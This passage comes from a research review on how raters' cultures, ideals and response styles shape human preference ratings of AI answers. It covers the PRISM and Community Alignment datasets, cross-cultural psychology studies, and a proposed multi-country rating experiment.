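A rater's choice may also reflect what she knows about other people rather than how she sees herself. A Japanese rater may want to be confident and think highly of herself, but still choose B because she knows how managers in Japan react to boasting. The ratings would look the same under either explanation, but they should generalise differently. A rater who admires modesty would presumably also look for it in a wedding speech, whereas knowing about annual reviews would not help her judge one.

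### Ideal emotions

The best evidence that people judge others by their own ideals concerns emotions. The Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the feelings people have (actual affect) from those they would like to have (ideal affect), much as Higgins distinguished the actual from the ideal self. *A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 data sets with over 31,000 participants and found that cultures differed more in ideal affect than in actual affect. European Americans wanted excitement and other high-energy feelings more than East Asian Americans and East Asians did, and this difference has lasted. European Americans have also come to value calm more than they used to, so a culture's ideals can change while a data set is still in use.

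Tsai's group has repeatedly tested whether people's ideal affect, meaning the emotions they want to feel, influences whom they choose. Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2014), in *Choosing a Physician Depends on How You Want to Feel*, found that people prefer doctors whose emotional manner matches their ideal affect, partly because they trust those doctors more. For instance, the more people wanted to feel excitement, the more likely they were to choose a doctor who promoted it. Sims and Tsai (2014), in *Patients Respond More Positively to Physicians Who Focus on Their Ideal Affect*, extended the finding to how people respond to a doctor.

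A doctoral thesis from the same research, also titled *Choosing a physician depends on how you want to feel* (Sims, 2013), compared how people wanted to feel with how they actually felt. Across its five studies, people's actual feelings did not predict which doctor they preferred. If people choose between AI answers to an administrator the way they choose between doctors, this suggests that they judge the answers by their ideals rather than by how they evaluate themselves. But a person can feel calm all week and still have a high or low opinion of herself, so the thesis doesn't settle the matter.

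The experiments on leaders are closer to a rater's task because participants had to pick one candidate from a set. In *Leader Choices Reflect Cultural Differences in Ideal Affect*, Bencharit, Blevins and colleagues (2025) showed 449 university students three equally qualified candidates to lead a student organisation. The candidates' profiles included a photograph, their education and internships, and adjectives they had used to describe themselves. One candidate was excited, one calm and one neutral. The faces matched the participant's ethnicity and gender, so a preference for one's own group could not explain the choice.

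When the organisation was growing, the odds of choosing the excited candidate were 2.76 times as high among European Americans as among Hong Kong Chinese. If, for example, a third of the Hong Kong students had chosen that candidate, about 58 per cent of the European Americans would have done so. East Asian Americans chose much as European Americans did. When the organisation was in decline, the three groups did not differ reliably. Cultural differences in preference can therefore depend on the situation in the prompt, so raters who disagree about an appraisal of a good year might agree about an appraisal of a bad one.

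In a separate study, Bencharit and colleagues asked 304 adults to imagine the ideal leader for an organisation they belonged to, and also measured their ideal affect. These data allow an estimate of how much of the cultural difference ideal affect accounted for. The Americans valued excitement 0.11 points more than the Hong Kong participants, on a scale adjusted for how each person uses ratings. Each additional point was associated with rating the ideal leader 0.34 points more excited. Multiplying the two gives about 0.04 points. For an organisation in a period of growth, European Americans rated their ideal leader 0.22 points more excited than the Hong Kong participants did, so on these figures ideal affect accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. Bencharit and colleagues describe the difference as fully mediated by ideal affect, because the remainder was not statistically significant,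 but they also call the indirect effect small.

The results for calm fit the theory less well. The Hong Kong students' odds of choosing the calm leader during growth were 2.78 times those of European Americans, yet the two groups valued calm about equally for themselves. In the study of ideal leaders, people who valued calm more wanted calmer leaders, but the cultures did not differ in how much they valued calm, so this could not explain the cultural difference. Something else must have produced it, perhaps a shared idea of how a leader should behave.

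Similar patterns appear in other decisions. Bencharit and colleagues cite studies in which European Americans were more likely than East Asians to share resources with excited partners and to hire excited job applicants. They also cite a comparison of official photographs in which top US leaders were over six times as likely as top Chinese leaders to have excited smiles.

*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2025) used a dictionary that scores words for pleasantness and emotional intensity, and found that American social media users wrote more intensely than Chinese users, whether the content was positive or negative. If people also like to read the style in which they write, American raters should be more tolerant than Chinese raters of an assistant that responds enthusiastically to every draft, but the study did not test what people like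 to read.

### The role people want an AI to have

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied preferences about AI directly in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. The team included Tsai and Hazel Markus, who helped to develop the theory of independent and interdependent selves. They reasoned that people with an independent self see their surroundings as a background to act upon, while people with an interdependent self expect their surroundings to act upon them. Because an AI system is part of a person's surroundings, they predicted that people with an independent self would want control over it and people with an interdependent self would want a connection with it.

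A pilot survey first tested the premise with 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Participants saw seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes ran between a person and the environment, and chose the one that showed the ideal relationship. The pictures were scored from 1, where the environment strongly influences the person, to 7, where the person strongly influences the environment. The European Americans averaged 4.47, the African Americans 4.20 and the Chinese 3.62.

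The main survey used new participants and, after attention checks, included answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six imaginary future systems, which managed homes, looked after people's well-being, improved teamwork, taught students, monitored endangered species or detected errors in a factory. Participants rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected to it. From each of nine pairs of descriptions, they then chose the one closer to their ideal AI, such as an AI with feelings or one without.

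These are the average ratings, followed by the percentages who chose each description:

| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Gives care but also needs it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
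| Takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Has a physical form where possible | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| Acts spontaneously | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| Behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Interacts on terms set by the AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The ninth pair contrasted an impersonal algorithm with an AI that maintains a personal connection. In one group, 21 per cent chose the AI with the personal connection, compared with 36 per cent in the second group and 66 per cent in the third.

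The three groups differed greatly in what they wanted the AI to be like. Group membership accounted for about 33 per cent of the variation in the combined score for the nine pairs and 17 per cent of the variation in wanting a connection, but only 5 per cent in wanting control. The Chinese respondents cared less about control than the other groups did, but still rated it well above the scale's midpoint. The African Americans did not differ reliably from the European Americans on control, and fell between the other two groups on connection and on the combined score.

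These results suggest that, in the case of the administrator's request, Chinese raters would be more willing than European Americans to accept an assistant that volunteers a criticism. But the survey contains no AI answers, and none of its six systems is a chatbot that drafts documents. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether these stated preferences predict how people behave with real AI. For example, someone who likes the idea of a machine with feelings may be annoyed when one interrupts her work.

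The link to the self is also indirect, because the people who chose the arrow pictures were not the people who described their ideal AI. The two surveys can show that groups differ in both respects, but not that individuals who want to be influenced by their surroundings also want an autonomous AI. Any other difference between the groups could explain the result. A further doubt is that African Americans did not differ reliably from European Americans in their ideal relationship with the environment in the pilot, but wanted more connection and a more influential AI in the main survey. Either the pictures are too crude to detect a real difference between the two groups, or something other than this view of the self affects what people want.

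Ge and colleagues found that the importance people placed on control over AI and connection with it accounted for a little under half of the difference in combined score between Chinese people and European Americans. However, these are also opinions about AI, so they cannot explain where such opinions come from.

The Chinese respondents were also younger than the European Americans (32 on average, compared with 40) and more often men (70 per cent, compared with 46 per cent). The researchers excluded a third of the Chinese respondents for failing attention checks, but only about a tenth of the European Americans. The cultural differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they put the excluded respondents back. The Chinese group answered in Chinese and the European Americans in English, so words such as "autonomy" may have meant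 slightly different things to them.

In later research on chatbots, Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) found a similar regional difference but suggest a different cause, anthropomorphism, which is the tendency to attribute human qualities to things. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* reports their two studies, which had 1,659 participants in total. In the first, 675 university students imagined talking to a chatbot and to a human. Students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot more, relative to the human, than students with a European background did. They were also more approving of someone else who formed a social bond with a chatbot.

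If anthropomorphism is the cause, a person's model of the self may have little to do with it. Ge and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that people can treat an object as active and alive without likening it to a human, and that the concept of anthropomorphism comes from a culture that draws a sharp line between people and things. Familiarity may matter too, but Folk and his colleagues found that greater exposure to social chatbots in East Asia did not fully explain their results, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. Participants in both studies responded to hypothetical situations.

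Online posts are less artificial than survey answers. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analysed about one million social media discussions of these systems in the United States and China. Chinese users tended to treat the systems as a source of pleasure and wrote about them positively. They also saw those with voices or bodies as warmer and more competent. American users were more interested in what the systems could do and had mixed feelings about them. These findings agree with the surveys, although users in the two countries were often discussing different products, and people who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users.

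### Raters' personalities

A few projects have connected raters' traits to their opinions of real AI output. In *Personality Matters* (2025), participants worked with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on tasks that took several exchanges. The researchers used the Keirsey questionnaire to sort participants into Rationals, Idealists, Guardians and Artisans. On a data analysis task, Rationals rated GPT-4 up to 1.5 points higher than Claude 3.5, while Artisans showed only slight preferences on any task. Participants' written comments suggest that they also applied different standards. Rationals mentioned precision and task completion, while Idealists were more concerned with whether the system had understood them.

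This is reasonable evidence that a person's traits can affect a rating. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a rater's view of the self, because a Keirsey type summarizes someone's habits and tastes, and a Rational may be proud or ashamed of being one. The two AI systems also differ in so many ways that we can't tell which feature the Rationals liked. Comparing Answers A and B would be more informative, since they differ mainly in how the administrator presents herself.

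### Simulated raters

One data set combines descriptions of the ideal self with choices between AI answers, but a language model made the choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, tested a new way of pooling the preferences of people who disagree. They needed raters whose preferences they knew exactly, so they simulated 200, each based on an American who had answered about 500 questions for an earlier project.

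The summary of each person's answers ends with three short texts, in their own words, describing their ideal, ought and actual selves. One woman would like more patience and self-control and mentions her tendency to be selfish. She thinks she ought to help more with the dishes. She describes her actual self as generous and writes that she would put everyone's needs before her own every time.

Aouad and colleagues gave each summary to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, along with pairs of answers from a collection that Anthropic had used to train assistants to be helpful. They asked which answer would be more helpful to that person and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They did this for 43,834 pairs. The probabilities for two simulated people differed by 10 percentage points on average. In one pair, a user complains about a mean boss. The model gave the reply with more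 questions about the boss's behaviour a probability of 85 per cent for one simulated rater and 50 per cent for another.

These preferences don't have to be realistic in every detail to test a statistical method, but realism matters a great deal for learning how the self affects ratings, because the language model produced the link between the two that needs testing. If GPT-4o-mini chooses answer B on behalf of someone who hopes to be modest, we learn that GPT-4o-mini associates modest people with modest prose, but the real person might have chosen A.

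Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that language models given such summaries predict people's answers to other survey questions with about 88 per cent accuracy. But answering a survey question about one's habits is a different task from choosing between two AI answers. The summaries also contain dozens of other scores, from religious attendance to financial literacy, so the effect of the three self-descriptions is hard to isolate. Everyone in the sample was American.

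Simulated raters may also show stronger preferences than people do. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) examined about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and an AI model based on GPT-4 Turbo. All favoured similar personality traits in the answers, the AI model most strongly and the experts least. The researchers suggest that the AI model may follow simpler rules. A study of culture that uses simulated raters could therefore find a clear effect where real raters would show a weak one. Newer models may imitate people better, but finding out requires comparing them with real raters.

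### A direct test

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that measured both raters' self-evaluation or ideal selves and which AI answers they chose in more than one culture. Such a study may exist. If it doesn't, all the parts needed for one are already available, and it would not be especially expensive to run.

The choice of countries matters most. Including Canada and Japan would connect the results to the older research, and including Pakistan would separate ideals from self-evaluation. Mexico would be a useful fourth country because its culture is supposedly interdependent, yet its members still self-enhance. Raters should have grown up in the country they represent, because Bencharit and colleagues found that East Asian Americans choose much as other Americans do.

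Each rater would compare perhaps 20 pairs of answers like A and B, in random order and on a range of subjects. The draft for the administrator changes both who gets the credit and whether the answer names a weakness, so the researchers would need separate pairs that vary each one alone. Half of the prompts would ask for a modest answer, and half would not say how modest the answer should be. A few control pairs would differ only in accuracy. If raters from different countries disagreed just as much about the control pairs, the cause would probably be something like translation or carelessness.

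The same raters would describe themselves on another day, so that questions about modesty did not influence their choices. They would rate their actual, ideal and ought selves on a list of traits that includes self-confidence and modesty, and choose one of the arrow pictures from Ge's pilot survey. They would also say which answer a manager in their country would prefer, to separate their own taste from their knowledge of local offices.

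To analyse the results, the researchers could let the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry model vary from rater to rater:

r(A) − r(B) = c + b1 × ideal + b2 × self + b3 × independence × unrequested

"Ideal" is how much the rater wants to be self-confident, "self" is how favourably she judges herself, and "independence" is how much she sees people as acting on their surroundings. "Unrequested" is 1 when the user expressed no preference and −1 when the user asked for modesty. The constant c covers everything else, and each country has its own value of c for each kind of request. b1 will be above zero if raters follow their ideals, b2 if they follow their self-evaluation, and b3 if the assistant's role matters.

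Even a real effect could be hard to detect. Suppose b1 is 0.3 for each standard deviation of the ideal, and two countries differ by half a standard deviation. The difference in reward between the countries is then 0.15, enough for raters to choose A about 54 per cent of the time instead of 50. If each rater made one choice, researchers would need about 2,400 raters in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points. With 20 choices per rater, a few hundred raters in each country might be enough, provided that raters within a country were fairly similar.

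The researchers could also give half of the raters company-style guidelines and let the others use their own judgement. If the guidelines removed the differences between countries, companies could control the effect through their instructions. To test whether a rater's view of the self affects the ratings, the researchers could have raters do Salvador's writing task about family and friends first and check whether their ratings change.

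Raters' ideals may well predict their choices within every country without explaining the differences between countries. Bencharit's research found this pattern with calm leaders. If the same is true of AI answers, a company could not predict a country's ratings from its people's ideals and would have to collect ratings there.

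## How far do raters in different countries disagree about AI answers?

Researchers have collected ratings of AI answers from people in dozens of countries, though mostly without asking them how they see themselves. The ratings therefore can't explain why someone preferred an answer, but they give some idea of how closely people's preferences are related to their country.

### PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to widen the range of people who rate AI. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Their British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep any one region from dominating.

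Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any topic, two about something that mattered to the participant, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree about. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, replied in about 50 words. The participant then scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to the participant. The conversation continued with whichever model had scored highest. This produced 68,371 scored replies. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply, so raters' own tastes could influence the scores much more than in a project like InstructGPT.

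The researchers ranked the 21 models by how often each one's answers outscored the others', and the ranking changed with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than in the whole sample. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa.

The top ten models had similar scores, so a shift of several places could reflect only a small change in score. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, the ranking changed a good deal between draws, with no difference in geography to explain it. The shifts of seven places are also among the largest across 21 models and several regions, and the largest of many noisy numbers will usually look impressive.

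The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversies and poorly in conversations where participants could choose any topic, while Claude 2 did the opposite. This affects comparisons between countries because people in different places ask about different things. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. If Americans also disliked how a model handles abortion, its low American score would partly reflect how often they asked about it. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking the models on a subset of participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation, but people could still choose different controversies.

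Some participants happened to send almost the same message. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked some version of "Does God exist?" The researchers found that individuals' preferences still differed when the question was the same.

Raters within one country also disagreed considerably. When the most popular model among Americans appeared with three others picked at random, Americans preferred it 45 per cent of the time. Chance would give 25 per cent, so Americans shared some tastes, but they preferred one of the other three models more than half the time.

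Participants disagreed about whether an AI should share their values. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Ratings for being factual, fluent and helpful averaged between 86 and 89. Ratings for reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

### What the participants asked for in their own words

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to write a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned in 49 per cent of replies, followed by friendly helpfulness (23 per cent), and practical usefulness and politeness (22 per cent each).

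Even the people who asked for truth wanted different things. Most wrote only words like "factual" or "accurate". Of those who explained what they meant, some wanted expert consensus with sources, others wanted all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular facts or facts they thought political correctness suppresses. An answer about vaccines that cites health authorities would please those who wanted expert consensus but might annoy those who wanted unpopular or suppressed facts. In one PRISM conversation, a participant dismissed factually correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

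On other subjects, people wanted opposite things. Of the respondents who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to, 33 per cent did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent were against.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then compared regions, holding other characteristics constant. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for truthfulness. People from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty. People from the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to want an AI that adapts to the user or the situation.

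Gender and education made differences nearly as large. Men were about 13 points less likely than others to ask for friendly helpfulness. People with a graduate or professional degree were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. So if an American company replaced its raters who have these degrees with people who don't, what its raters ask for could change about as much as if it had recruited in another part of the world.

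All of these figures are tentative. The researchers made no predictions in advance and tested 13 values against about ten characteristics, so some of the differences probably arose by chance. Sorting the replies also involved judgement, and the two human coders' agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who doesn't mention politeness in a 40-word reply may also still expect it.

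People's stated preferences may also differ from their choices. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants had called important and the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations for errors and found two in which the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Even if Latin Americans care less about truthfulness when they write to a researcher, they may not tolerate more errors when they rate answers.

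Only 12 of the 1,500 people asked for a humble AI in their replies. But the replies were about how the AI itself should behave, and someone who doesn't think to ask for a humble chatbot may still dislike a boastful self-appraisal it writes for her.

### Fifteen thousand people and four answers

PRISM's national samples are small outside Britain and the United States. A team led from Meta ran a much larger survey, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race.

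The team wrote 60 everyday requests, such as ideas for a funny wedding toast or advice on public speaking. Each participant saw a random 20 and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. Professional translators put nearly all the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In India, half of the participants chose Hindi and half chose English.

One of the four answers was the default, meaning what Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote when simply asked for a short reply. The researchers had the same model write the other three so that they differed in the values they expressed. For 70 per cent of the requests, the values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll:

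- Traditional versus secular-rational values. Traditional answers stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride. Secular-rational answers stress reason and individual choice, and are more open to social change.
- Survival versus self-expression values. Survival answers stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression answers stress personal autonomy, tolerance and having a say in decisions.

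To illustrate the first dimension, the researchers imagine a user who writes that he is struggling with a loss. A traditional answer would affirm his faith, while a secular one might remind him that healing takes time. Of the three answers in the survey, two took opposite sides and the third was balanced.

A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Scoring for self-expression and survival worked the same way. A person's position on each dimension was the average of her scores. Suppose a woman in Lyon sees seven requests about tradition. She takes the default three times and picks one secular-rational answer, two balanced ones and one traditional one. Defaults don't count, so her score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 0.5.

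Scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, clustering around the middle but spreading widely on both dimensions. Each country had many people who preferred secular answers and many who preferred traditional ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the two dimensions did not explain variation between countries on these requests, although they explain much of it in the World Values Survey.

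They suggest this is because the requests were so ordinary. The World Values Survey asks how important God is in your life and whether abortion can be justified. An Indian and an Italian who would answer those questions very differently may still want the same kind of help with a headline for a holiday blog. If so, opinion polls are a poor guide to how a country's raters will judge most of what an assistant writes.

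### Problems with the survey's scores

Some of the spread within countries must be noise. About 14 of each person's 20 requests involved one of the two dimensions, so roughly seven involved each. Americans chose the default 61 per cent of the time, which leaves about three usable choices per dimension. If all Americans had identical tastes and picked at random among the three remaining answers, averages of three choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many people would seem to have distinctly traditional or secular tastes by chance. The survey is evidence that Americans don't all choose alike, but it probably overstates how far apart their settled preferences are.

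Leaving out the defaults may also hide a difference between countries. The default mostly reflected self-expression values, so the researchers excluded it to keep it from skewing the scores. But people chose it 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India, so excluding it removed far more of the Americans' choices than the Indians'.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the default always counted as a self-expression answer, that people chose it as often on those requests as on the rest, and that their other choices averaged 0.5 in every country. Americans would then average about 0.81 and Indians about 0.68 with the defaults included. The real difference could be smaller or larger. Zhang and colleagues report that restoring the defaults moved every country's scores towards self-expression, though many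 people in each country stayed on the survival side.

It isn't clear why Indian raters chose the default so much less often. They may have liked its values or style less, or translation may have made it less appealing. Careless, random choices would move any country's rate towards 25 per cent, but nearly three quarters of the Indian choices would have to be random to explain the whole gap with the United States.

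### How the models compared

Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 AI models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which values the answers expressed. Its judgements matched human labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time on the answers people had already labelled. In English, almost every model's answers favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese did so less strongly, and some models' answers in Hindi expressed more traditional and survival values. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

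The researchers report that the models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The test is demanding because people have to pass on both dimensions. If 64 per cent passed on each and the two were unrelated, only 41 per cent would pass on both.

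An American could choose the default 15 times out of 20 and still count as unmatched because of the other five choices, so the 59 per cent figure does not mean that people disliked that share of the answers. The comparison also uses averages over a few choices for each person, but averages over all the requests, repeated 20 times, for each model. Chance therefore spreads out the people's averages far more than the models', and the models would look more uniform even if they were really as varied as the people.

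The evidence that the models lean one way is stronger than the evidence for the 41 per cent figure. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a model asked for an answer four times gave no traditional or survival answers. Raters cannot choose an answer they are not shown, which limits what a reward model can learn from their choices.

### Safety and offensiveness

Some earlier projects studied whether people in different countries agree about which AI answers are acceptable. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings of people's conversations with a chatbot, collected from a large and deliberately varied group. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses these ratings to test whether language models can simulate human judgements, describes the larger of the two DICES collections. It has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. The 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United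 States and India, and each question received about 72 responses on average.

Safety ratings may miss differences in taste that would affect which of two harmless answers people prefer. In one conversation, a user says he is fine, and the chatbot replies that he doesn't have to talk to it if he doesn't want to. Raters had to say whether the reply was unsafe for any reason. One person might find it considerate and another cold, but it is hard to see why either would call it unsafe.

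The design has an advantage over PRISM, where nearly every participant wrote a different prompt. When Americans and Indians judge the same reply, differences in what people asked can't explain their disagreements, and researchers can distinguish disagreement between the two countries from disagreement among Americans.

*D3CODE* (2024) extended the comparison to 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions, who judged whether language was offensive. *D3CODE* argues that people disagree about offensiveness because of their individual moral values as well as the norms of their society. If so, knowing a rater's country would leave much of her judgement unexplained.

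After the five-country survey, Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can now compare raters from different countries on ordinary requests as well as on safety. Zhang and colleagues also mention Aya, a collection in eight languages that separates prompts harmful everywhere from those harmful only in a particular culture.

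### Between countries and within them

The share of people choosing the default is the clearest national difference in these data, so it is a useful test of how much country matters. If we pick two Americans at random and look at one choice by each, the chance that only one of them took the default is 2 × 0.61 × 0.39, or about 48 per cent. For an American and an Indian, it is (0.61 × 0.65) + (0.39 × 0.35), or about 53 per cent. Replacing one American with an Indian therefore raises the chance of disagreement by only five or six points.

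With the five countries weighted equally, differences between their averages account for about 3 per cent of the variance (a measure of how much the choices vary) in whether someone took the default. The other 97 per cent includes disagreement between people in the same country, each person's own inconsistency, and the effect of the particular request. For example, the same person may like the default on public speaking but dislike it for a wedding toast.

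Country seems to matter more on other subjects. In the survey of ideal AI by Ge and colleagues, group membership accounted for about a third of the variation in the combined score. But that score was built from nine answers rather than one, which cancels out some of the noise in each answer and makes any difference between groups look larger relative to the noise that remains. The groups also included China, which was not among Zhang's five countries.

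The evidence is patchy across topics. For everyday requests, countries differ little in the values people choose when the default is set aside, and more in how readily people accept the default. National differences might be larger on controversial subjects, since opinion polls find them there. PRISM covers such subjects, but it can't establish whether this is true because its participants chose their own questions and its regional samples are small. The safety data are better designed for comparing countries but cover a narrower kind of judgement.

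None of these projects isolates modesty or self-praise. Zhang and colleagues came closest to the psychologists' distinction between independent and interdependent selves by including some requests whose answers ranged from individualist to collectivist. But they concentrated on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions because a smaller preliminary study, with about 200 people per country, had suggested that preferences varied most on those.

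### What a small average difference can do

A national difference can be clear in a large body of preference data even if it hardly helps to predict one person's choice. Suppose raters in one country choose the modest version of an answer 52 per cent of the time and raters in another choose it 48 per cent of the time. Guessing a rater's country from a single choice would be barely more accurate than chance. But with 10,000 independent choices from each country, chance would rarely produce a gap of even two points, so a four-point gap would almost certainly reflect a real difference between the two groups.

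Tuning can enlarge this difference between countries. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 52 per cent preference for the modest version corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.08 in its favour, and a 48 per cent preference to the same difference against it. In their experiments with direct preference optimisation, Zhang and colleagues mostly set τ, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, at 0.05. If the starting model wrote both versions equally often, the exact solution at that setting would favour the preferred version by odds of exp(0.08/0.05), or about 5 to 1. A model tuned on the first country's ratings would write the modest version about 83 per cent of the time, and one tuned on the second country's about 17 per cent.

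That result depends on the two countries being on opposite sides of 50 per cent. If raters chose the modest version 70 per cent of the time in one country and 66 per cent in the other, the gap would still be four points, but both tuned models would almost always write modestly. Their behaviour would no longer reflect the cultural difference or the preferences of the third of raters who chose the bolder version.

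Real choices aren't independent either, because the same raters make many of them. For example, 40 people in each country might supply the 10,000 choices, with individuals' rates of choosing the modest version typically differing by ten points from their country's average. The luck of who was hired would then produce a typical gap of more than two points between the countries, and a gap of four could easily be chance. A company with a small rater pool in Manila may therefore mistake its raters' own preferences for those of Filipinos in general. Hiring more raters would reduce this error, but collecting more choices from the same ones would not.

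### Why country is a poor stand-in for culture

Most data sets record a rater's country because it is easy to record. But cultural teachings about modesty or authority also vary within a country, depending on factors such as language, religion and education. In India, for example, Zhang and colleagues let participants choose between Hindi and English, although hundreds of millions of Indians speak neither as their main language.

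Raters may also be untypical of their country. Every PRISM participant spoke English and did paid tasks online. The Community Alignment raters needed some English too, even when they were rating answers in Hindi or Portuguese. Before the researchers selected a more balanced subset, 69 per cent of the Indian raters were men and 74 per cent were under 35. More than three quarters of the American raters had a degree. Indian and American raters in such a pool may disagree partly because one group is younger and more male.

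Grouping countries into regions makes this worse. PRISM's regions mostly contain few countries, and according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the African participants all came from one. The Mistral model's rise of seven places "in Africa" may therefore reflect the preferences of one country's English-speaking Prolific users. The gap between Japan and Pakistan in the research on self-esteem suggests that a single average for Asia would be misleading.

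National averages can also hide a minority's disagreement. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 Americans choosing one model for everybody. The model chosen by an all-White panel tended to suit the US population slightly better on average than the one chosen by a representative panel, but it suited non-White Americans worse.

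## Could the differences come from how people rate rather than from what they value?

Two raters can like an answer equally and still score it differently, because people have habits in how they use a rating scale, regardless of what they are rating. Psychologists call such a habit a response style. If response styles differ between countries, some of the national differences in surveys and preference data may reflect how people use the scale rather than what they value.

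### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Suppose raters in two countries score ten answers from 1 to 7. Both groups love eight of the answers and hate two. Raters in the first country give 7s and 1s, which average 5.8. Raters in the second avoid the ends of the scale and give 6s and 2s, which average 5.2. A company comparing these averages would conclude that its assistant is less popular in the second country, although both groups hold the same opinions.

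Researchers often assume that East Asians prefer the middle of a scale, but few studies have demonstrated it, as Che and Lee note in *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans* (2025). Chen, Lee and Stevenson did so in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995), by comparing how 5,162 high-school students answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. The Japanese students chose the midpoint for 17.0 questions on average, the Taiwanese for 15.0, the Canadians for 12.7 and the Americans for 11.7. The Americans used the two ends for 15.0 questions, and the other three groups for 12.4 to 13.0. Canadians, who represent the West in much of the research on self-evaluation, used the ends about as often as the Japanese.

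To see whether these habits distorted comparisons between countries, Chen and colleagues merged the seven points into three, so that a 5 counted the same as a 7. They then also left out the midpoint. Japanese and American students had differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions, and they still differed on 46 after the first change and 47 after the second. But the number of differences between Canadians and Americans fell from 27 to 16. Merging points discards information, which could explain part of the fall, but a response style can also create small differences more easily than large ones. Countries often differ only slightly in how they judge AI answers, so preference data may resemble the Canadian-American comparison more closely.

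Avoiding the ends of a rating scale can also hide a difference. In Heine's study of ideals, the Japanese students were further from their ideal selves than the Canadians were. If the Japanese students also used a narrower part of the scale, their true distance would be larger than the one he measured.

### The tendency to agree

Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Suppose two groups rate the same draft from 1 to 7, first for how modest it is and then for how boastful it is. One group answers 4 and 4, and the other answers 5 and 5. A researcher who asked only about modesty would think the second group found the draft more modest. Asking about boastfulness too reveals the habit, because the second group also gives the higher rating for the opposite quality.

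In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (2016), Smith, Vignoles and colleagues studied 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. Differences between cultural groups accounted for about a quarter of the variance both in how much people agreed with statements and in how often they used the ends of the scale. People agreed with statements more in cultures that value harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence.

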